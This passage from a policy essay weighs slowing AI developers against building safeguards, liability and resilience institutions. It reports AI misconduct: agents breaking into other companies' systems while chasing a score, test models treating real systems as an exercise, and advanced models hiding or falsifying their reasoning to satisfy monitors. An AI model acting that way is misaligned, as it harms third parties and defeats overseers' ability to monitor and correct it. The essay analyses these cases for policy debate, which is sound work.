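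Prevention also has to continue through changes of government. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that safety cooperation takes years or decades of commitment, while political cycles are much shorter. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government. President Trump ended that requirement when he rescinded the order.

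Asking for an institute is about as easy as asking for a pause, and somebody else would pay for either. The 2023 letter asked for both. A pause also stops being easy once a government agrees to it and somebody has to enforce it. The ease of making demands therefore explains why critics demand more than they build, but not why they would favour restraint in particular. Only the simplicity of the message explains that, since "Pause AI" fits on a placard better than "fund a standards body". This may matter a lot, but it is a guess about campaigning rather than a finding.

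### When institutions may come too late

Someone who expects dangerous AI soon has a better reason to put restraint first. Suppose a new institute needs five years to become useful, and a donor thinks there is a 70% chance that dangerous AI will arrive before then. The institute's expected protection is then only 30% of what it would be if it were sure to be ready in time. Suppose also that a campaign has a 50% chance of winning a pause within a year, that the pause would protect people equally well, and that there is a 15% chance that dangerous AI arrives first. The campaign's expected protection is 0.5 × 0.85, or about 43% on the same scale. The donor should therefore choose the campaign, even if the institute is certain to open.

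The answer depends heavily on the one-year figure. If a treaty between America and China also took five years, the advantage would disappear. Some infrastructure takes a long time to build, such as the European standards, which are late. But the British institute already exists and can report on a new model within days. Short timelines are therefore a much better argument against founding new institutions than against expanding existing ones.

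### Liability that stops at a company's assets

Liability law gives companies a reason to prevent harm by making them pay for it. That reason weakens when the damages could exceed what a company owns, because a bankrupt company can't pay the rest. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.

Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets and runs a 1% risk each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the developer can lose only its $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $500 million a year would save society twice what it cost, but the developer would lose money by adopting it.

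Compulsory insurance can narrow this gap. Each year the insurer charges for the expected loss, and it lowers the premium if the developer takes more care. Trout proposed this for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), together with liability for certain catastrophes regardless of fault. He would cap that liability well above what the developers could pay themselves.

Insurers have limits too. In his 2025 article, Trout estimated that commercial insurers would cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Adding the developer's own $10 billion puts $30 billion at stake. The safeguard would then save the developer and its insurer a combined $300 million a year, which is still less than the $500 million it would cost.

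Trout reported strong evidence of this problem in environmental law, where requiring companies to carry insurance has improved outcomes. To his surprise, he concluded that it wasn't the main problem in AI. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay a $20 billion claim. He was less sure about the start-ups, but Anthropic was worth about $60 billion when he wrote and is worth many times that now. He also doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to hold $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. He thought the race for market share, the spillovers from safety research and the overconfidence of founders mattered more.

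That conclusion depends on the size of the accident. Trout chose $20 billion because insurers could cover it, but some of the disasters people worry about would cost far more. A $1 trillion claim would bankrupt most companies, and no company could compensate anyone for human extinction. Companies' limited assets therefore matter most for the catastrophes that commercial insurance can't cover.

A rich company may also escape paying because nobody can prove that it caused the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. They have more incentive when they bear the cost directly. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies, such as travel agencies, that use another firm's chatbot. Because they suffer when it gives bad advice, they are willing to pay for a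 safer one.

### Blocked, rejected or out of reach

Critics may have asked for infrastructure and lost, rather than overlooked it. The US government has resisted international rules, for example. If opposition from governments or companies is the main obstacle, telling critics to care more about infrastructure won't help much. The opposition isn't uniform, though, since the same administration wants a bigger budget for CAISI.

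Britain's institute is much better funded than CAISI, even though prevention is just as invisible in Britain and open letters take just as little effort there. The difference probably has more to do with the two governments than with the habits of critics. Industry lobbying could be part of the reason, and so could the ambitions of particular ministers.

Other critics have considered infrastructure and decided that it wouldn't work. Soares, for example, dismisses security measures for this reason, and calling that neglect doesn't answer his objection.

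Some evidence would help to tell these explanations apart:

- If critics have overlooked infrastructure, offering them a specific project they could fund should bring in money. If they have rejected it on the merits, the offer should change little, although those who mainly fear loss of control might still support safeguards against misuse.
- If opponents are blocking it, lobbying records and failed bills should show critics asking for it and companies or officials resisting. Obernolte's withdrawn amendment doesn't settle this, because he didn't give opposition as his reason.
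- If short timelines are the cause, critics who expect dangerous AI later should give more of their time and money to institutions.
- If invisibility is the cause, budgets should jump after an incident and then drift down. Britain's October package fits the first half of that pattern, and it is too early to know about the second.

More than one explanation could be true, and whatever critics believe, their power is limited. Campaign groups can't make a developer hand over an unreleased model, and even government institutes test mostly by invitation. Campaign groups also can't compel companies to report incidents or allocate public money. Critics can design tests, draft standards, research verification and lobby for larger budgets, so any charge of neglect against them should be judged on those activities.

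## Why build safeguards instead of slowing developers?

People who would rather build safeguards than slow developers have different reasons. Some think engineers learn to make AI safe only by building and using it, and some want defenders to have the best models before attackers do. Others think that limits on developers are too easy to escape, that society can speed up protective technology instead, or that a campaign for a pause would end in a bad law.

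These arguments are strongest against a complete halt, and when the main danger is misuse, where a good defence protects people from any attacker. They are weaker against a modest slowdown, and weaker still if the main danger is an AI system that nobody can control.

### Learning safety by building AI

Nora Belrose (2023) made this argument in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, during the September 2023 debate over a pause. She described alignment, the work of getting an AI system to do what people intend, as a loop in which researchers watch how a model behaves, choose a correction, apply it and watch again. She argued that a pause breaks this loop because researchers can then test their ideas only on models they already handle fairly well.

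Belrose expected a pause to return alignment research to its state before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020. Researchers then had nothing like a general-purpose AI to experiment on. They mostly wrote theory, and she thought little of it helped with the systems companies went on to build.

Belrose also thought that modern AI is unusually easy to correct. Researchers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with the connections in a child's brain. Training repeatedly makes small changes to these numbers to improve the model's performance. She argued that this process would almost surely weaken a secret plan to harm people, since the plan wouldn't help the model perform better.

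She also worried about how a pause would end. The chip performance available at a given price had been doubling every two and a half years. A ten-year pause would cover four doublings, so the same budget would then buy 16 times the computing power, and developers could start using it all at once. That could cause a sudden jump in capability, which she considered the main source of catastrophic risk because nobody would have practised on the models in between.

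Chris Koopman and Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute updated the argument in *The problem with pausing data centers* (2026). They pointed out that in the three years since the 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause, nobody had paused, the loss of control that the signers feared hadn't happened, and the products had improved. By their figure, GPT-5 makes things up 80% less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model. They questioned whether a pause would help, arguing that people can design institutions only for a technology they understand, and that they come to understand it by using it.

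Koopman and Frazier also wrote that nobody had proposed a feasible system of governance in those three years. That is unfair to the signers of the 2023 letter, which proposed several parts of such a system. Three years without a catastrophe are also weaker evidence than they sound. If the chance of a catastrophe had been 5% in each year, the chance of getting through all three without one would have been about 86%. The models are also more capable now than in 2023.

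OpenAI's July breach, which came after both pieces, exposes a gap in Belrose's reasoning. She expected training to remove bad behaviour that doesn't help a model score well, but OpenAI's agents broke into other companies because they were trying to score well. Her supporters can reply that the loop worked, since the failure was small, people noticed it, and testers now know more about how to contain such a model. That reply holds for failures that people can survive and learn from, but those who want to slow down first doubt that loss of control would be one of them.

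Even if Belrose is right, her argument applies mostly to a freeze. Under pacing, safety researchers still get new models, but later and with more time to study each one. Amodei (2026) asked for this kind of slowing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. If safety comes from working with each generation of models, more time with each should help, provided companies spend it on safety.

### Defenders need the best models

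In the summer of 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to ask for a pause. He cited the July breach, two similar incidents during tests of Anthropic's and Meta's models, and a Stanford team's use of AI to make new viruses.

Londoño (2026) answered Senator Sanders for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, in *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*. At Anthropic and Meta, testers had given the models internet access by mistake, and Anthropic's model had treated real systems as part of the exercise. Londoño blamed the testers for that. The Stanford viruses attack bacteria, including strains that had become resistant to a natural virus, so doctors might one day use the viruses to treat infections that drugs no longer cure.

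He took the OpenAI case more seriously. The model had found new ways into real systems without seeing their source code. But a criminal group with a slightly weaker model might have done the same by using more people. Defenders with the strongest models can find such openings first. If the leading developers pause, the models that attackers use will catch up, and defenders will lose that advantage.

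If defenders have a six-month lead, a six-month pause that binds only the leading developers would erase it. Losing that lead matters a lot if defenders need a stronger model than attackers have, but less if they mainly need time to patch, which Project Glasswing suggests is now the bigger problem. Defenders would keep their current models during a pause, and a newer model that finds thousands more vulnerabilities doesn't help a hospital that hasn't patched the ones already found.

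Londoño's side can reasonably answer that better models can write and test patches as well as find security holes. Attackers who ignore the law also won't pause. The argument depends on whom a pause would bind and how much of the repair work AI can do. It is strong if only a few American companies would pause while their rivals continue, but much weaker if the pause would also cover the developers whose models attackers use.

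Defenders could also get a lead without anyone changing the pace of development. In August, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in the company's *The Future is for Everyone* that developers give the government early versions of new models during training and lend it engineers to repair critical systems. The public would get the finished model with little or no delay. The government's gain would depend on whether the early version could already find the flaws that the finished model will find.

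Zuckerberg also argued that wide access to powerful AI is safer than restricted access. If only one person had a superintelligent hacking tool, they could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to make every system more secure. This is too optimistic about defenders. An attacker needs only one opening, while a school or small-town water company has to find and close every opening in its systems, usually with no security staff.

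### Resilience protects people whoever builds the dangerous system

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. They expected it to transform society over decades while people stayed in control of it. They wanted resilience to be the overarching approach to catastrophic risks, and warned that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal in their sense. In slides with the same title, Narayanan summarized the advice for policymakers as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion," where diffusion means the spread of AI into ordinary use.

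The two made their fullest case against limits on developers in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Controlling nuclear weapons took treaties, inspectors and decades of diplomacy, but it was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They see no such bottleneck for AI, because the main techniques are well known and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. A limit on dangerous models would therefore fail if even one developer escaped it.

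Limiting developers has a serious weakness, because the limit must hold every developer who could build a dangerous model. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are 20 such developers and a limit has a 95% chance of holding each one. The chance of holding all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the limit fails but an attacker still has to get past four separate defences, each with a 50% chance of stopping the attack, the attack succeeds one time in 16.

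Most of the defences Kapoor and Narayanan propose are mundane. Companies that make DNA to order can screen what customers ask for, and governments can track who gets dangerous materials. Trusted experts can try to make a dangerous compound with AI's help and report the gaps they find. Schools, hospitals and power grids can get the kind of AI-assisted security tests that technology companies already run on themselves. All of these measures also help against attackers who don't use AI.

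Building safeguards also has a precedent in computer security. Programmers have long had free tools that find software flaws on a scale no person could match. Attackers had the same tools, but defenders benefited more because they had deeper access to their own systems. The transition to the internet was rough, and for a while 15-year-olds could knock major websites offline. Governments still didn't restrict access to computers, and security improved through better software, faster patching and payments to people who reported flaws.

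Kapoor and Narayanan worry that to enforce a limit and keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, a government would have to license models and restrict the ones people can download. It might go on to control what researchers publish. They compare this with the American government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials eventually abandoned most of those controls, and online banking now depends on encryption.

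Others reach the same conclusion from more pessimistic premises. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that widely available models could lead to mass deaths, but thinks a strict regime to stop their spread would be ineffective and harmful to freedom. Koonin, in a Hoover Institution paper, expects sustained restraint to fail because compliance is hard to verify, countries will follow their own interests, and people will want the benefits of AI. He favours shaping how AI develops and strengthening resilience.

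These writers mostly have misuse in mind, but Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, extends the idea to AI systems that have already escaped human control. He calls resilience "highly tractable," while slowing development is politically contentious and alignment is technically uncertain. In one of his examples, robots stop working unless a human-run facility regularly renews their permission, and their hardware enforces this so that software can't override it. In another, power stations keep a physical shutdown that hacking can't bypass. Designers don't have to outsmart a superintelligent system if they can rely on physical and mathematical limits that it can't get around.

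He also wants reserves of food, medicine and power, so that leaders could shut down networks or electricity in an emergency without causing another disaster. A leader who expects a shutdown to kill millions will hesitate, perhaps for too long.

Some of this work seems less tractable than claimed. Gruetzemacher concedes that preparing for the worst scenarios would need significant resources and that it's unclear which organisation could manage the work. He also notes that researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but no state has acted on the results. His better candidates are automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash, which engineers could start installing now with fairly little political difficulty.

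Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge a similar difficulty. Resilience requires legislators, several agencies and thousands of local bodies to act together, and they don't think the US government is good at that. Restricting a few companies can take a single presidential order. So resilience may be less controversial than a slowdown but harder to carry out.

The deeper disagreement is over how capable AI will become. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* forecasts that recursive self-improvement will begin within 2 to 10 years and produce models so capable that calculations about what AI can't do will no longer matter. In the earlier example, a system able to design a pathogen, disguise the order and talk a guard into opening a door might get past all four defences at once, in which case four would protect people little better than one. *AI is not normal technology* (2026),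 an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues more narrowly that biological weapons are the most concrete catastrophic risk and that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about AI's abilities have already failed or soon will.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise of a rapid jump. Gruetzemacher doesn't need to reject it, because some of his measures are meant to work even against a superintelligence, though he admits that his physical limits don't stop a machine from persuading people. Narayanan and Kapoor also have a stronger reply that doesn't depend on whether a rapid jump will happen. Any limit on developers may fail, for example because someone finds a much cheaper way to train models, and a society without resilience would then have no other protection.

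That is a very good reason to build resilience, but a weaker reason to build it *instead of* slowing developers. If a limit delays a dangerous model by six months, hospitals have six more months to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan accept a mild form of this argument, since they think voluntary testing before release could give defenders more time if done well.

### Speeding up the protective technologies

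In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, the principle of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. The order in which inventions arrive can matter more than the overall pace. For example, it is much better to have a vaccine before somebody engineers the virus than a year after.

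Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They distinguished three kinds of technology that reduce risk. Safety technologies make a risky technology less dangerous, defensive technologies protect people against it, and substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk. In virus research, for instance, better laboratory containment is a safety technology, a vaccine is a defensive one, and a method that doesn't need the live virus is a substitute.

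Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, developed this idea into a programme for people who like technology and dislike central control. In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), he called it defensive acceleration, or d/acc. His examples include cleaning indoor air with filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light, detecting outbreaks early, developing vaccines faster, making software and hardware more secure, and building systems such as Community Notes, in which users of a social network attach corrections to misleading posts. He prefers defences that don't require an authority to decide who the good people are.

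Suppose that in four years AI will let an amateur make a dangerous virus, but fitting public buildings with air filters will take six. People would be exposed for two years. Delaying the AI by two years would close that gap, and so could building more filter factories to finish the installation in four years. Building factories is the more attractive option because it requires money and a willing government rather than the compliance of every capable developer. But if installation takes at least five years regardless of spending, people would still be exposed for a year unless AI were slowed or access to it restricted.

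One fair objection to speeding up AI for biology in general is that the same research often helps both attackers and defenders, since a model that is good at designing vaccines also contains a lot of information about viruses. The objection hardly applies to air filters, which are useless to an attacker. Choosing projects well avoids much of this problem, and Zuckerberg's August essay contains two reasonable candidates: tighter control over the production of harmful materials, which he thinks governments can police more easily than knowledge, and faster approval of new treatments.

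The originators of this idea proposed it alongside restraint. Bostrom's principle includes slowing dangerous technologies. In a January 2025 follow-up, *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin favoured trying liability rules first. If those proved too weak, he suggested that governments should be able to cut the world's AI computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two.

### A pause campaign may produce a bad law

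Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, wrote *Press Play To Continue* for people who already believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. The essay followed a March 2026 bill by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to stop the construction of data centres. Leicht argued that such campaigns will probably fail, and that success could be worse than failure.

Leicht expected failure because the support comes from both political extremes, with Sanders on the left and Senator Josh Hawley sympathetic on the right. Bills usually need moderates' support to reach 60 votes in the Senate. The moderate Democrats Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the data-centre bill within hours, and Leicht thought others would see opposing it as an easy way to show that they weren't against technology.

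If a pause became law, people worried about jobs, electricity and the power of technology companies would have more influence over its details than people worried about catastrophe. The law might stop new data centres without restricting what companies do in existing ones. The election calendar would make this worse, because politicians facing an election would choose a domestic moratorium that Congress could pass before the presidential primaries over a treaty that would take far longer.

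A pause in America alone would send computing power, money and researchers to other countries. Leicht thinks the present situation is lucky because AI needs huge data centres that governments can see, several private companies compete to build it, and democracies control most of the supply chain. A one-country pause could lose these advantages. He therefore considers this second-best version of a pause the worst outcome, although in most areas of policy a partial win would still be progress. Belrose made a similar point in 2023, predicting that companies would exploit loopholes and that lifting the pause would become a culture war.

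Clare (2023) observes in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics* that people who block new housing never describe themselves that way. They ask for affordable homes and protection for birds, which are hard to object to. Campaigners could conclude that demanding good safety standards is more likely to succeed than demanding a stop, even if the standards also slow AI development.

Leicht's own plan has three steps. Governments would first require transparency, safety reporting and whistleblower protection, and hire people who can understand what the companies report. They would then build a closely supervised market for independent assessors. Finally, they would use what the assessors find to pass narrow laws against specific failures.

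Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project would accept the sequence Leicht fears. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then negotiate hard for an international slowdown. If China still seems determined to race, development would resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and America's lead over China is much shorter than that.

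That plan answers Leicht only if the government can restart development when the talks fail. A president acting for strategic reasons might do that. A moratorium that Congress passed because of concerns about jobs and electricity bills would be harder to lift, because most of its supporters wouldn't care how the talks with China had gone.

The midterm elections of November 2026 tested part of Leicht's argument. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, reported that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, utility bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups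 did well, and Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

Leicht had said that pause campaigns were doing lasting damage to AI politics for people who care about safety. Eight months later the politics looked better for them, which is modest evidence against his claim. If AI decided few votes, the Democrats' victory is weak evidence of what the public wants done about AI. OpenAI's breach and the September statements by company heads had also changed the debate since he wrote. And people who voted for a candidate supported by a safety group did not necessarily want a pause.

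The campaign issues fit his argument better. Jobs, bills and chatbots are close to what he expected a broad coalition to care about, with catastrophe well down the list. His most important claim was that Congress would pass the domestic half of a pause and put off the treaty. The elections couldn't test that because Congress has passed neither. President Trump would still have to sign any legislation.

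Leicht may have been wrong that no moderates were ready to propose a milder version of a pause. By September, Amodei was proposing roughly that, a slower pace without a halt, and the heads of several rival companies said they agreed. These supporters are powerful, but they aren't lawmakers, and nobody has shown that pause campaigners influenced them.

### Leaving safety to the companies

Leicht, Kapoor and Narayanan all want governments to build something. Some of the best-known opponents of a slowdown want much less.

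Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers and would lose business in a slowdown. *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that he had urged the industry to run as fast as it could, on the stage where Amodei had earlier asked it to check its own record. Huang said that "the market forces are already there" and that each company should pace itself until it is confident of releasing something the market would appreciate, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). He also said that speed should not mean releasing unsafe products, according to the Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. But Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, pointed out that he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero only weeks after saying that labs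 should pace themselves if they felt out of control.

Markets reward the kinds of safety that customers notice but give companies little reason to prevent rare catastrophes. Huang's argument therefore supports each firm's own product testing but gives no reason to fund a public institute. Someone who is sure the risk of catastrophe is zero would presumably see little need for an institute to work on preventing it.

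Zuckerberg appeals to liability instead. In a post on X quoted by Huamani, he wrote that AI companies face "significant liability" and that every lab has the responsibility and the incentive to move at whatever pace lets it train its models safely. That incentive is weakest for the largest disasters, and liability also needs some infrastructure. A court deciding whether a developer was careless would want standards that define reasonable care and records of earlier incidents, so his argument supports building both.

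His August essay goes further than the September post. Besides lending engineers and sharing early models, he promised that Meta's independent directors would approve its safety criteria and review each release against them, and he suggested an industry-wide version. But he opposed a rigid review timeline for every model and warned that even a month's delay could end America's lead. So he supports public infrastructure that helps the government defend itself, but is much less supportive of any that could delay a release. Platformer noted that many of his policy proposals suit Meta's business, including faster approval of data centres and fewer restrictions on training data. That is a reason to examine them closely, though some may still be good ideas.

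Opposition to pacing also comes from outside the companies that sell chips or train leading models. Ravi Kumar S (2026), chief executive of the IT services company Cognizant, argued against pacing in *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier*, published in TIME on 28 September. A day later, Huang's Nvidia and Zuckerberg's Meta signed the White House accord, so both companies do accept controls and audits, at least while these are voluntary.

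People who want AI to move fast could also have a selfish reason to pay for more safeguards. RAND counts managing large-scale AI risk as one of five races between countries, alongside advancing the technology, adopting it across the economy, gaining military power from it and dominating the global market. Accidents, misuse and disruption reduce the benefits a country gets from AI, and good testing and incident response would limit those losses.

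## Why slow developers first?

People who would slow developers first seldom object to safeguards. They think nobody yet knows how to build a safeguard against an AI system that permanently escapes human control, and that the institutions needed for the other dangers can't keep up with the present pace of development. In both cases, they think safeguards mainly need more time.

### A double standard about what is feasible

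Before 2023, few people who worried about AI took slowing it seriously. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes people around Grace who had spent about 15 years trying to design a safe superhuman AI and had found it very hard. They usually dismissed the idea of persuading others not to build a dangerous one as hopelessly ambitious. Grace complained that they gave up on this enormous political problem without much thought, after taking on an enormous technical one with enthusiasm. Her first guess was that slowing AI was "probably" right, but she mainly wanted people to judge both projects by the same standard.

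One reason for the dismissal was a belief that nobody can hold back a profitable technology. Grace answered with a list of valuable technologies that people had slowed out of caution or for ethical reasons, including nuclear power, fracking, geoengineering and strep A vaccines. American regulators barred human trials of those vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year. Her most useful example is probably human cloning and genetic modification, because hardly any country pursues them even though no agreement forbids it and a country might gain an advantage. China imprisoned someone who edited the genes of babies.

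Grace also thought that people imagined restraint too dramatically, as either sabotage or a world government. Restraint could mean that researchers turn down certain jobs, funders move their money, or developers agree in advance on when to hold a model back. She also noticed that people tended to treat any limit that isn't permanent as worthless, even though a five-year delay would still be valuable.

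Her list refutes the claim that valuable technologies always get built as fast as possible. It is weaker evidence that anyone can slow AI in particular. Two of the technologies on it are cloning and nuclear weapons, but cloning never attracted hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and several countries built nuclear weapons.

The best objection is that if careful developers slow down, careless ones will build advanced AI first. Grace replied that this assumes an arms race, and that AI may be a different game. Suppose two rivals each decide whether to build. Each loses 1 unit by building, and a rival that builds alone takes 10 units from the other. Each should build, whatever the other does. Now suppose that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which everyone loses 10 and neither rival takes anything from the other. Building alone now yields −1 on average, while each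 gets 0 if neither builds. If one builds, the other gets −6 on average by building too and −10 by holding back. So each should do whatever the other does.

Grace pointed out that her numbers are invented, and changing them changes the answer. If the chance of disaster is only 10%, building is the better choice again. But extinction is surely much worse than losing a contest. If it counts as a loss of 100, building alone at a 10% risk is worth −2, so each rival does better to hold back as long as the other does too. A developer that holds back alone still does worse than one that races. Her reply is therefore a good argument for seeking an agreement but a poor one for stopping alone, at least while the risk is nearer 10% than certainty.

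### Safeguards against a system more capable than its makers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares argued for stopping AI development in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, would kill everyone if anyone built it with methods like today's. Their colleagues Scher, Abecassis et al. (2025) proposed a policy based on this concern, and gave the reasons for it, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

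The first reason is that an AI system's behaviour emerges from the hundreds of billions of numbers or more that training sets, rather than from instructions engineers write line by line. Belrose found it reassuring that researchers can read and change every one of these numbers. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody understands them well enough to give a system a particular goal by editing them, or to predict with any certainty how it will act in situations unlike its training.

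Developers also haven't solved the easier versions of the problem. Despite their efforts, models still lie to users and find unintended ways to score well. Scher and colleagues expect the harder versions to appear only when a system is so capable that people couldn't recover from a mistake. Engineers normally make a technology safe by studying its failures, but here the most informative failure might kill everyone.

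The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio explained why rules might not hold either. In his *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, a developer gives an AI system a goal and a set of limits. If the system can't easily reach the goal within those limits, it has a reason to search for readings of them that permit what the developer meant to forbid, much as a company's lawyers search for loopholes. Legislators can close a loophole after a company has used it, but Bengio doubts that people would get many chances to make such fixes with a superintelligence.

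Some of the newest evidence comes from inside the companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates at the two developers. These sources said that the strongest unreleased models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Researchers have long monitored models by reading the reasoning they write out before acting. According to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a misleading version that satisfies the monitors.

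The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't examine the tests or tell how many employees agree. Some insiders think the problem is fixable. Still, they describe a safeguard that worked on weaker models and is failing on stronger ones, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect.

Employees at both companies have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. Internal use would keep the models away from criminals, but it would do much less to prevent loss of control. For example, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were unreleased. An Anthropic spokesperson also told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

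The strongest objection to stopping is that AI could soon do much of the alignment research, in which case a halt would lose the best researchers just as they became available. Scher and colleagues accept that relying on AI in this way might work if a company had a careful plan, but call it an irresponsible gamble. The first systems able to help may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. The developer would also have to trust these systems, or control them well enough to get honest work from them, which is part of the problem they are meant to solve.

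This reply shows that the plan could fail, but not how likely it is to fail. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% of respondents put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10% or more if someone builds AI that can outperform people at everything. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the proposal calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, but the case for slowing down doesn't depend on that stronger claim.

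The case for slowing developers has to address what people would lose in the meantime. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within a decade. Bengio replies that it is better to find the cure for cancer a bit later than to gamble everyone's life on finding it sooner. His argument is persuasive for a delay of a few years. A halt lasting decades would mean many more deaths, and the choice would depend far more on how high the risk is.

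### Where resilience stops helping

Scher and colleagues divide the dangers of AI by whether people could recover from them. Mass unemployment, cyberattacks, engineered diseases and AI-assisted dictatorship could all be unprecedented catastrophes, but humanity would probably survive them, whereas it could not recover if AI systems took power permanently. Resilience depends on recovery, which requires people to be alive and to control enough of the world to rebuild it.

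Suppose a society's defences stop 99% of serious attempts to cause harm. The chance of stopping all of 100 attempts is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so at least one will probably succeed. These defences are still very good protection against cyberattacks on hospitals, because although patients may die, engineers then repair the systems and make the next attack harder. But they are poor protection against an AI system taking permanent control, since nobody could improve the defences afterwards.

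Resilience is therefore a fair answer to many kinds of misuse. The attacker is usually a person or small group who needs materials and accomplices and can be caught. Scher and colleagues only partly agree. They suspect that some technologies will always favour the attacker, possibly including biological weapons. Even where defenders eventually win, there may be a period when AI can already attack critical systems but hasn't yet helped to secure them.

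Gruetzemacher's physical shutdown switches don't require anyone to outwit a superintelligence, but somebody has to notice the danger and decide to use them. A system might prevent that by misleading its monitors or persuading people not to act. The switches would help most against a system that is dangerous but clumsy, like the agents in July, which is reason enough to install them.

Kapoor and Narayanan raise a harder objection, that any limit on developers may also fail and leave an unprepared society with no protection. Supporters of a halt have no real answer except to build resilience as well. They have no reason to refuse, since Scher and colleagues call resilience a noble aim and object only to relying on it.

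### Institutions that can't be hurried

The argument so far is about loss of control. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that the other dangers also call for a slower pace, even if technical research goes well. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can act on its own for long periods and is at least as good as the most capable people at every mental task.

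They list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as something at least as bad as 100 million deaths:

- AI systems with the wrong goals seize power.
- A person or group uses obedient AI to dominate everyone else.
- A country starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI first.
- Repeated disruptions weaken society until it collapses.
- People hand over more and more decisions to AI because their competitors do, until nobody is really in charge.

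Alignment research can remove only the danger that AI will disobey people. Even if AI were perfectly obedient, America and China would still need an agreement that keeps the loser of a race from attacking the winner. Agreements and laws depend on negotiation, public debate and changes of habit, which people can't speed up the way they can speed up research. A race makes this worse because developers keep their work secret from one another, and therefore from the public, which then can't debate it.

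People who disagree about a pause mostly accept that politics is slow. Bengio wrote that laws, regulators and treaties take many years, if not decades. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree. The EU, for example, has postponed its rules for high-risk AI.

One objection is that slowing AI also slows safety research, since researchers learn most from the newest models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that this may be true of technical research, but find it much less plausible for social problems. They concede that AI can help with social problems too, and cite evidence that language models improve political deliberation. But even with better deliberation, legislators and voters still have to be persuaded, and nobody has shown that AI can make that much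 faster.

They also argue that testing loses much of its value without the power to stop, using a simple framework from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer is safe as long as its most capable system stays below the level it knows how to handle. Alignment research raises that level, and tests measure how close the system is to it. If a test finds that the next model will exceed that level, the developer has to be able to hold the model back. A race between developers takes away that ability, so even an excellent testing institute can become nearly useless.

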